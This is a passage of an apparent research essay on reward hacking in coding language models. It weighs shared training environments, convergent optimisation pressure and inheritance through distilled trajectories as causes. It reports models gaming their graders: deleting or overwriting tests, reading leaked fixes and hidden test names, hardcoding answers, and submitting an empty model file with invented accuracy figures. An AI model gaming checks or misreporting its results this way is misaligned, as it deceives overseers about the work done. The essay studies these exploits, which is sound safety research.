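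Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) names SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench among the sources of its RL tasks, alongside environments the company built itself. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of the environments for another large RL run, including open ones such as SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and R2E-Gym. At least two developers have therefore taken RL tasks from SWE-Gym.

Other developers used the same collections for supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA took tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and reused the resulting trajectories in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Mistral ran an agent in SWE-Gym to produce examples for *Devstral* (2025), and Moonshot trained *Kimi-Dev* (2025) on public SWE-smith trajectories. These examples are relevant to the shared-source explanation because they come from the same environments, while what a model can learn from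 them belongs under the inheritance explanation.

Several Chinese developers built their own tasks from GitHub data. DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of issues and pull requests for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and Xiaomi used issues for the model described in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Z.ai used issues and pull requests for both *GLM-4.5* (2025) and GLM-5, and it set up GLM-5's environments with a framework called RepoLaunch.

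| Model | Stated source of software tasks | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, own environments | RL |
| Avalon-M1 | Open environments including SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and R2E-Gym | RL |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect's public Environments Hub | RL |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 own tasks from GitHub | RL |
| GLM-5 | Over 10,000 own environments from GitHub | RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | About 120,000 own code tasks, most from GitHub | RL |
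| Nemotron 3 Super | SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench | SFT |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym subset, SWE-rebench | SFT |
| Devstral | SWE-Gym | SFT |
| Kimi-Dev | SWE-smith trajectories | SFT |

Some of these shared environments were exploitable. The *Avalon-M1* audit found that SWE-Gym exposed the original fix and that SWE-rebench V2 returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Two developers drew RL tasks from one public dataset that had an answer leak, which comes close to supporting the shared-source explanation. But both developers knew about leaks of this kind and worked to close them. The Avalon team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during its run, and the Qwen Team removed the most obvious routes to the answer from its repositories and blocked others. Developers who start from the same environment may therefore train their models on somewhat different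 versions of it.

The shared datasets may also be a small part of the training. Besides using public tasks directly, the Qwen Team inserted new bugs into repositories from SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and two other collections to make about 800,000 tasks. SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks would be 0.3% of that, though this is only a rough guide because the team's report doesn't give the proportions in the final RL mix. The new tasks also still relied on other people's packaged repositories and test suites. If a package leaks solutions or its tests are weak, every task made from it may have the same problem.

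Separately built collections can also overlap, since nearly all of them draw on public GitHub projects. Two labs that use the same popular project could end up with the same bug, fix and tests without sharing any data. Both labs' models would then be exposed to any flaw in the maintainer's tests.

### Environment hubs

Public hubs make whole environments easier to reuse. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where contributors publish each environment as a Python module with a standard entry point, so others can install, run and build on it. The company used environments from the hub throughout the training and evaluation of *INTELLECT-3*. NVIDIA has released most of the 21 environments from the main RL stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* through a similar library, NeMo Gym.

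A flaw in an environment on a hub can reach everyone who installs it, but a fix reaches only users who update. The Environments Hub keeps old versions available, so a lab can stay on one. Hubs also help turn benchmarks into training material. Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments, and Barber and Denain note that some of these are based on prominent benchmarks.

Environments can also pass from one model developer to another, so one lab's mistake can end up in another lab's training run. The open environments in the *Avalon-M1* audit included the "MiMo coding environment", which shares its name with Xiaomi's models and had reference solutions on a branch inside the sandbox. Xiaomi says it repeatedly confirmed that MiMo-V2-Flash did not hack its own training environments, so there is no sign that both models learned the same exploit there.

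The hubs explain little of the reward hacking at the companies whose models first drew attention to it. Kourabi and Patel present Prime Intellect as an exception in a market where most environments are closed, and no public document shows OpenAI or Anthropic training on environments from a hub.

### Benchmarks as targets and templates

Developers usually keep benchmark tasks out of training. Mehta and Chen, for example, excluded every task drawn from a repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE. But labs still use the same benchmarks to track training. The Qwen Team and Xiaomi both plotted SWE-bench Verified scores during their RL runs. If a hack earns credit on a benchmark, a version of the model that uses it will score higher, and a developer who keeps the best-scoring version will keep the hack too. A benchmark can therefore favour the same exploit at several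 labs even if none of them trains on it. Xiaomi warned of a similar problem when it found an answer leak in SWE-bench's official images, which it said could cause reward hacking in training and inflate evaluation scores.

SWE-bench is also the template for much of the training material. SWE-Gym was built "in close alignment with SWE-Bench", and Surge's commercial coding tasks use the same format. Any weakness in the format itself would have spread to both. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving from simple tasks of this type towards ones that include other tools engineers use, such as issue trackers.

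Exploitable flaws are common in benchmarks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) summarises several audits. One found hacks for 323 of 1,968 terminal-based tasks (16%). Another, BenchJack, found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks and sorted them into eight classes.

The BenchJack result supports the shared-source explanation only if the teams behind the ten benchmarks copied flaws from one another. If the teams worked separately and made the same eight kinds of mistake, the result is evidence for convergent pressure, because it would mean graders tend to fail in the same ways whoever writes them. The summary does not show which happened.

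### Harnesses and recipes

Labs share harnesses more openly than anything else. Mistral used the open-source harness OpenHands to produce Devstral's training examples, and NVIDIA used it for both SFT and RL in *Nemotron 3 Super*. The Qwen Team used OpenHands as one of six harnesses, along with Anthropic's Claude Code and the small open-source program mini-SWE-agent. Surge and Prime Intellect each used a version of mini-SWE-agent. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model on each type of task in at least two harnesses so that it would not depend on a single harness.

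Some developers imitate harnesses they don't run. In the RL stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA used OpenHands as the underlying harness but copied the tool formats of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model therefore trained with much the same tools that Anthropic and OpenAI models use.

A harness affects which exploits are possible. For example, a model with an unrestricted command line and an internet connection can download a published fix. But a shared harness explains only why several models had the same opportunities. Models need to run commands and edit files to repair software, so most harnesses allow both, and labs would have offered many of these opportunities even without a shared harness.

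Habits a model learns in one harness may not carry over well to another. When the Qwen Team trained models on trajectories from one harness and tested them in a different one, the gains transferred only to a limited extent. Training in OpenHands, for instance, helped little in SWE-agent. That experiment measured ordinary coding skill, and reward hacking might transfer differently. If it transfers as poorly, a model that learns to reward hack in a shared harness would be less likely to do so in its company's own product.

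Recipes for building environments are easier to copy than the environments themselves, since a lab only needs to read a paper or reuse a script. According to Gui, builders usually clone the whole project and then reset it to its state before the fix. A builder who copies this step can also copy its side effects, such as leaving the later fix in the repository's history, where a model can find it. Xiaomi applied SWE-bench's official remedy for this leak to training images it had built itself, presumably because it had prepared them in a similar way.

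A shared recipe is a weak kind of shared source, because it is hard to tell a copied idea from a reinvented one. Grading code by running hidden tests is such an obvious method that labs would probably have settled on it without SWE-bench. A mistake in a particular preparation script is better evidence for the shared-source explanation, since it would have appeared in fewer places if SWE-bench's developers had corrected the script before anyone copied it. People write weak tests everywhere, so tests that are merely too weak do not count as evidence of a shared source.

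### The missing record

No public record shows that two frontier labs trained on the same exploitable vendor environment. The evidence that vendors sell the same environments to several labs comes from founders who describe non-exclusive sales and analysts who name likely customers. Even if two labs bought the same environment, it would explain a shared exploit only if both labs trained on it, both labs' checks missed the flaw, and both models found it. No public source documents any of these steps.

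The dates also make it harder to attribute reward hacking to the specialist market. METR saw reward hacking in o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and OpenAI and Anthropic trained all three models before or during that market's early growth. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Even in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described almost all the startups in the market as seed-stage companies.

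Most of the public datasets also came too late. SWE-Gym appeared after the o1 preview and only about two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R2E-Gym came out in the same month as o3. o1 can't have learned to hack from these datasets, and they are unlikely to have had much effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3.

Other possible sources existed early enough to have influenced the earliest models. SWE-bench and its training examples had been public since 2023, and OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified a month before the o1 preview. Scale AI was selling to all the labs in 2024, but Barber and Denain say such suppliers used to provide mainly human-labelled data, so a shared supplier in 2024 is weak evidence that the labs shared RL environments. For the earliest models, the most plausible shared source is the SWE-bench format and the public repositories behind it. A shared vendor is more plausible for models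 trained from late 2025, when labs were spending far more on environments.

Defenders of the shared-source explanation can reply that the lack of a public record means little, because the public would probably never have heard if two labs had trained on the same flawed package. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, closed labs publish few details of their training. Most vendors keep their environments private, and some don't know how their customers use them. Labs also build environments in-house, partly to keep rivals from learning what they train on.

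Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for the missing contracts. If labs would keep quiet whether or not they shared environments, their silence is very weak evidence either way, so the vendor-level claim remains a plausible guess. Secrecy explains the dates less well. A lab could have had an undisclosed private environment in 2024, but it could not have trained o1 on a public dataset that did not yet exist.

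## The case for convergent pressure: the same exploits without a shared source

OpenAI's o1 was reward hacking before SWE-Gym and its successors existed. That is awkward for the shared-source explanation, but it is what the convergent-pressure explanation predicts. The argument for convergent pressure has four steps:

1. A grader measures a proxy for what the developer wants.
2. Some behaviour that scores well on the proxy is not what the developer wanted.
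3. Training searches for high-scoring behaviour and tends to settle on the cheapest it finds.
4. Coding tasks have much the same structure everywhere (files to edit, tests to run, an exit code that reports success or failure), so the cheapest exploits are much the same too.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes grading as lossy compression, because many different behaviours get the same score. In the leap-day task, a proper repair and a deleted test can both earn 1. A version of step 2 is a theorem. Steps 3 and 4 are empirical. Step 4 matters most for the resemblance between labs, but researchers have tested it least.

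### What the mathematics establishes

The theorem comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns policies, meaning rules that assign a probability to each action in each situation; a trained model is one. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

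J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Suppose a model can do three things in the leap-day task. It can repair the parser (proxy 1, true 1), fail honestly (proxy 0, true 0) or delete the test (proxy 1, true 0). If a model must do the same thing every time, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The proxy ties repair with deletion, and the true reward ties deletion with honest failure. But language models choose actions probabilistically, which makes opposite rankings possible. A model that repairs the parser half the time and otherwise fails honestly scores 0.5 on both rewards. One that deletes the test 60% of the time and otherwise fails honestly scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it above the first model even though its true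 reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. Across all such probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Both rewards are therefore linear functions of the same frequencies, and two linear functions that differ in direction will order some pair of nearby points differently. Restricting the comparison to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, but restricting it to a finite list of policies can, as the three pure strategies show.

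The theorem guarantees that a bad pair of policies exists, but it doesn't address whether training ever moves from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that hackability leaves open whether the resulting policy does well or badly. The definition even counts behaviour with a high true reward and a low score, which training is unlikely to find. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

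A theorem about reward hacking in one sense of the term also needn't hold for what evaluators of coding models count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a baseline policy. A model might repair 10% of bugs before training, and afterwards repair 30% and delete the test in the other 70%. Its true reward has tripled relative to its starting point, so it isn't reward hacking by this definition, although anyone reading its trajectories would say it was.

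### Exploits from systems that had read nothing

Older search methods are the clearest cases of convergence because they couldn't have learned an exploit from written descriptions, as a language model might have. One example is GenProg, which repairs programs by simulated evolution. It makes random changes to the buggy code, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes, and breeds further variants from the best.

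*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts three of GenProg's exploits. When used to repair a sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list every time, because the tests checked only that the output was in order and an empty list always is. When a limit on processor time was part of the score, it produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. In another experiment, the grader compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many variants got perfect scores at once because one had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the grader gave every variant full marks when the files were missing.

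GenProg's removal of the files would count as tampering if a language model had done it, but it resulted from a random change rather than an attempt to attack the grader. GenProg and o3 share no vendor or dataset.

Many of GenProg's successes also turned out to be unintended solutions. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published repairs of GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Most had been counted as passing the tests only because the scoring software had errors. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It found at least as many correct repairs as the other three, and at least as many that passed the tests. When tests are weak, deleting code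 is an easy way to pass them, and even a simple search can find it.

Special-casing has an old counterpart too. The researcher Charles Ofria was evolving self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying faster. His system timed each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying during the test. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the programs performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

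The collection also includes cases outside code repair. A program evolved to play an unbounded version of noughts and crosses won by naming squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. A controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Lehman and colleagues observe, as in step 3 of the argument, that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the intended result.

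The collection can't show how often such exploits occur. Its organisers chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting, and nobody counted the experiments in which evolution worked as intended. Victoria Krakovna's much-cited list of specification gaming examples, which also covers reinforcement learning, has the same limitation. It draws partly on Lehman's collection, so the two are not independent evidence.

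These cases establish that tampering and special-casing can arise with no shared source and no prior reading. They resemble language models' exploits only in general kind, since none of these systems redefined an equality operator or fetched a fix from GitHub. They also show that which exploit is easiest to find depends on the search method. Random mutation can delete something in a single step, while a language model most easily finds the exploits it is already likely to write, which depend on its training text.

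### Models before and after reinforcement learning

If optimisation pressure causes hacking, models should hack more after RL than before it, whichever lab trained them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found this in their four before-and-after pairs of models, which came from DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and the OLMo project. Five of their eight settings did not involve programming. In one, a customer-service model could raise its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, the model could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. After RL the rate of exploits rose by an average of 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones.

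The non-coding increase matters because no coding environment, shared or not, could have directly taught a model to withhold a feedback link. But the habit could have generalised from coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL instils. If rewarded exploits did contribute, the model had to learn them somewhere, possibly in a shared environment.

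*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a larger gap between two models that DeepSeek trained from the same pretrained model, V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by RL alone. The benchmark's multi-step tasks, such as tracing a fault through a long log, have an honest solution as well as shortcuts. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

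The two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RL. But R1-Zero went directly from pretraining to RL, so it cannot have learned its exploits by imitating another model's trajectories in a fine-tuning stage. The exploits must have come from RL, the pretraining text, or both.

R1-Zero also shared its two most common categories of exploit, skipping required steps and tampering, with OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini. On the same tasks in the same harness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly took answers from files stored alongside the task or special-cased the checks. If the pressure of the task determined which exploits models used most, Gemini should have favored the same ones as the other models.

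According to the benchmark, the more RL-focused model hacked more at all four vendors covered. Two of those comparisons, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's, are persuasive. OpenAI's hacking rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. The Anthropic comparison is not persuasive, because it treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as more RL-focused than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%). The difference could be explained just as naturally if Anthropic improved its graders or penalised hacking in the months between.

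Better evidence for step 3 comes from a second version of each task, in which the honest solution is harder but the available exploits are the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard version, compared with 12 on the standard one. All 13 models, across every lab, hacked more on the hard version. R1-Zero's hack rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, though that increase is too small to be significant by itself.

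### Producing hacks on purpose

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of other changes, so some researchers run the RL themselves. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses gridworlds, small maps that an agent crosses one square at a time. Each of the relevant maps has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which tracks what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present.

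Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO. The observed and hidden rewards diverged only after training. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth across one arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the two 7-billion-parameter runs that learned the task ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and a bonus for varied output all failed to fix the problem. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models".

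That claim is too strong for the evidence. The designers deliberately built a gap between the two rewards into these maps. All the trained models came from one family. The prompts withheld the objective, so a model stepping back and forth on an arrow wasn't disobeying an instruction. The untrained models scored near the minimum on everything, so the absence of a gap before training may only mean that they weren't yet good enough to collect either reward.

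In Boat Race, completing laps would have earned an observed reward of roughly 50, more than twice what the exploit earned. Training reinforced the exploit, although it was worse by the grader's own measure, because the models found it first and never sampled a full lap.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied a setting closer to coding. Wu and Tang wanted to see hacking arise in models without habits from earlier RL, so they chose Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both date from late 2024, just before RL with automatic graders became a routine part of training. The models had to solve LeetCode programming problems and received a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. They could also overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to.

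Training went through the same three phases in both models, in all five repetitions:

- For about the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the test function but filled it with checks that the model's own solution then failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that they returned to rewriting the function, now with print statements that could not fail.

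By the end, Phi hacked in 99.9% of attempts and Llama in 78.9%. The models returned to hacking because honest reward was scarce. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, the weaker programmer, still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models turned to hacking sooner.

A related testbed, which Wu and Tang cite as concurrent work, gave Qwen3-4B the same loophole and named the test function in the prompt. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of attempts. Every run found the exploit within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end the model reward hacked in about 79% of test attempts. In another 14% it solved the problem *and* overwrote the function. An identical model trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked. The function had a different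 name during testing, so the model had learned something more general than writing `run_tests`. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, some printed the test values without checking them, and others checked wrong values that matched the model's own answer.

In these two testbeds, models from Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba all learned to overwrite the test function. A common history of RL can't explain this for Phi and Llama, so the result supports convergent pressure. But the models all trained on the same loophole, in problems from the same website, and the shared-source explanation also predicts that one flawed environment will teach different models the same exploit. Support for step 4 would require the same exploits to emerge in separately designed environments, which none of these experiments tested.

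### When training doesn't find the exploit

The main contrary result comes from *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, plus a secure grader to detect the hacks. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the harder ones was to alter the inputs the grader used to compute the expected answers. Every problem description contained a hint, disguised as a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

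EleutherAI then used RL to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trying many variations of the method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In the run the group shows, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of that rise came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests. The models learned to hack at a useful rate only when the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. Khalifa and colleagues had similar but milder trouble, with only two of their eight models learning to hack through RL alone.

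Pressure from an imperfect grader isn't sufficient to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI trained models against graders with known holes, gave them hints about the holes and rewarded them for exploiting them, but the models mostly kept writing ordinary code. The group had the resources for only limited training, so a longer run might have ended differently, but a lab whose models hack still has to explain how the hacking started.

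EleutherAI attributes the result partly to the Qwen family, but Qwen3-4B, a smaller member of that family, learned to overwrite its test function every time. A difference between the environments could explain this. In the test-overwriting testbed, every problem had the same loophole, so each success made the same trick more likely on the next problem. EleutherAI spread 26 exploits over 750 problems, or about 29 problems for each, and learning one exploit helped little with the rest. Nobody has tested this difference in isolation, and the two projects also differed in other ways.

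If the guess is right, convergent pressure would be strongest where a flaw recurs throughout a lab's own training set, whether or not any other lab has the same flaw. A company that builds 10,000 environments with one script containing a mistake creates the conditions of the test-overwriting testbed. If it buys environments from many vendors, each with its own mistakes, its training looks more like EleutherAI's.

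Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how the starting frequency of a hack affects its spread. Researchers trained a small Llama model to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. In one series the task was a story about an ancient forest, and only the secret word changed.

| Rewarded word | Outputs with the word before training | Training steps until half the outputs had it |
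|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are "just slow" and that no level of rarity is safe. The data support this for hacks as rare as about one output in 600. The lowest figures are uncertain because they match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. The data don't cover hacks that the model never produces, and Prime Intellect lists a non-zero starting probability among the conditions for hacking.

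The figures for Qwen3-4B fit this picture. At a rate of 0.09%, with 256 attempts per training step, the model would try to overwrite the tests about once every four steps, which was evidently often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. A coding exploit that takes five correct actions in a row might be thousands of times rarer, and a small research project would never see it. A frontier lab runs vastly more attempts, so it may find exploits that EleutherAI could not. Scale alone could therefore explain why several companies' models hack while academic replications struggle to reproduce the behavior.

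Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task, with the word "silver" as the hack. The hack took over fastest, after 38 steps, when the model got credit only for meeting every requirement at once, which it almost never did. With seven requirements and credit for each, it took 77 steps. It also took over fairly quickly, after 47 steps, when the visible task was so easy that the model had nothing left to gain from it. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which makes "silver" a violation, encouraged the hack because the rule also made the rest of the task harder to satisfy. Closing one loophole can strengthen the incentive to exploit others, and the Qwen Team's model kept finding shortcuts after the team removed the most obvious routes to the fix.

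### What the models already knew

If RL can only amplify what a model already does occasionally, that initial behavior still needs an explanation. EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment shows that models with similar ability to find exploits can differ widely in how often they use them without being told to. The group trained several models on examples of 13 exploit types and then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

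EleutherAI switched to GPT-OSS for its further RL work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has since trained the same model by RL on hackable coding environments, and found that prior training in good character did not prevent reward hacking. But GPT-OSS already hacked often on one of the study's tests before that training began. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deliberately tells the model about the grader's weakness, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents before RL starts. Such experiments show what RL does with an exploit that a model already knows about, but they can't show that RL would have discovered the exploit on its own.

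Public models may also know about exploits without the experimenter's help, because accounts of reward hacking have been on the web for years. Lehman and colleagues published the story of the deleted answer files in 2018, so it could be in the training data of any model that learned from a large collection of later web text. Çağatan and Zhao worried that models would recognise their maps, so they described them as sparingly as possible. Wu and Tang chose older models, which rules out earlier RL with automatic graders but not earlier exposure to such accounts. Before its RL, OLMo had also learned from the outputs of two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. The OLMo pair showed the smallest increase from RL of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested.

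A model may, however, not need to know about cheating to start developing an exploit. In Wu and Tang's experiment, many attempts rewrote the test function from the first training step, before RL had taught the models anything. Wu and Tang call this failed hacking, but those early versions contained real checks, which the models' own solutions failed. A model trying to cheat is unlikely to have written them. A simpler reading is that the models were writing a few tests to go with their code, as programmers often do, and happened to give their test function the same name as the grader's, so theirs replaced it. RL then favoured versions that checked less and less. On that reading, the exploit grew out of an ordinary coding habit that every lab's models learn from the same public code.

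## A third explanation: habits passed on through model outputs and text

Labs also fine-tune their models on trajectories from other companies' models and train them on web text that includes accounts of models cheating. The inheritance explanation is that a hack could pass between labs by either route, even if they never shared an environment.

Suppose a teacher model attempts the leap-day task 100 times. It repairs the parser in 27 attempts, rewrites the failing test in 3, and fails without cheating in 70. A developer who keeps only the attempts that pass has 30 left, and 10% of those are hacks. This method, called outcome filtering, is a common way to clean fine-tuning data, but it removes only the failures and keeps the successful hacks. The problem is worse on harder tasks. If the teacher had repaired the parser only 7 times and still rewritten the test 3 times, hacks would be 30% of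 the filtered data.

### Countdown-Code: a few hacks in the training data

Khalifa and colleagues tested this route in Countdown-Code, their arithmetic puzzle with an editable checker. In one puzzle, the model must make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. It returns both the puzzle file, which has a blank for the answer, and the checker. It can therefore fill in the blank honestly, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the checker. A hack earns the proxy reward for passing the checker but not the true reward for solving the original puzzle.

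The researchers collected about 16,000 trajectories from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 with a proxy reward of 1. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but when it couldn't find a solution it sometimes changed the checker to accept anything. About 1.2% of the remaining trajectories, or roughly 190, were hacks.

They then trained eight small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. With RL alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the real puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's trajectories and repeated the RL. Their hacking rates started near zero, but most of the models began to exploit the checker within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its final test attempts. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B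 hardly hacked.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end. The hacking seen with the unfiltered data therefore came from the roughly 190 hacks among o4-mini's outputs, rather than from fine-tuning on its outputs in general.

In another test, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 trajectories and replaced honest ones with hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20%. All three models tested started hacking earlier when the share was higher. Llama 3.2 3B ended with a hacking rate of about 80% at every share. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. Both reached roughly 45–52% with 10% or 20% hacks.

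The share of hacks in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 trajectories, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000. The larger dataset also contained many more honest trajectories, which could have separately affected the result. Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of attempts after RL alone, but in only 19% when it was first fine-tuned on a dataset in which 95% of trajectories were honest. Fine-tuning on mostly honest trajectories may therefore have reduced hacking in a model that would have found the exploit anyway.

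### Inheriting a particular exploit

Khalifa and colleagues also sorted two models' hacks by type. Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned from o4-mini's trajectories before RL, rewrote the checker in practically every hack. Qwen2.5-3B, which had only RL, never rewrote the checker and changed the target instead. On the puzzle with target 57, it worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B left the answer blank and replaced the checking function with one that always returned true, much as o4-mini had done.

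So inheritance may determine which exploit a model uses as well as how often it hacks. If so, models from different labs that were fine-tuned on the same teacher's outputs could share an exploit, even an odd one, and would look as if they had trained in the same environment. This makes it harder to infer an exploit's origin from its form.

But the comparison has weaknesses. One model has more than twice as many parameters as the other, and size alone might change which exploit a model prefers. The researchers also updated all the weights of the smaller model but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger one. A better comparison would use one model with and without the fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B won't work for this because it never learned to hack by RL alone. Qwen2.5-3B could work, since the researchers fine-tuned it on hacks for the contamination test, but they broke down its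 hacks by form only for the version trained with RL alone.

The trained models also cheated differently on other problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, they cheated mostly by hardcoding the answers to the tests they could see. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a general tendency to exploit the grader rather than a specific technique. A model might therefore inherit a particular exploit only for tasks that resemble its teacher's.

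Another limit is that Countdown-Code used the same puzzle and editable checker for the teacher's trajectories and the later RL, so the inherited exploit still worked. A lab that fine-tunes on a rival's outputs would normally run RL in its own environments. If its graders restore the test files before scoring, rewriting them earns no reward, and RL should make that inherited habit rarer.

### Which developers train on whose outputs

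Developers of open models often name the models they used as teachers. In *SWE-Lego*, a project led from Huawei, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B to produce trajectories on repository tasks. The teacher sometimes cheated by looking through the repository's history, so they removed the relevant history. They also discarded low-quality trajectories that had passed the tests, such as those that modified the tests, reducing the set from about 14,600 to 14,100. The discarded trajectories were about 3% of those that passed, compared with 1.2% in Countdown-Code, though some may have had other faults. The student resolved 41.0% of benchmark tasks when trained on the filtered set and 40.4% when trained on the unfiltered one, so developers have some reason to filter even if they care only about scores.

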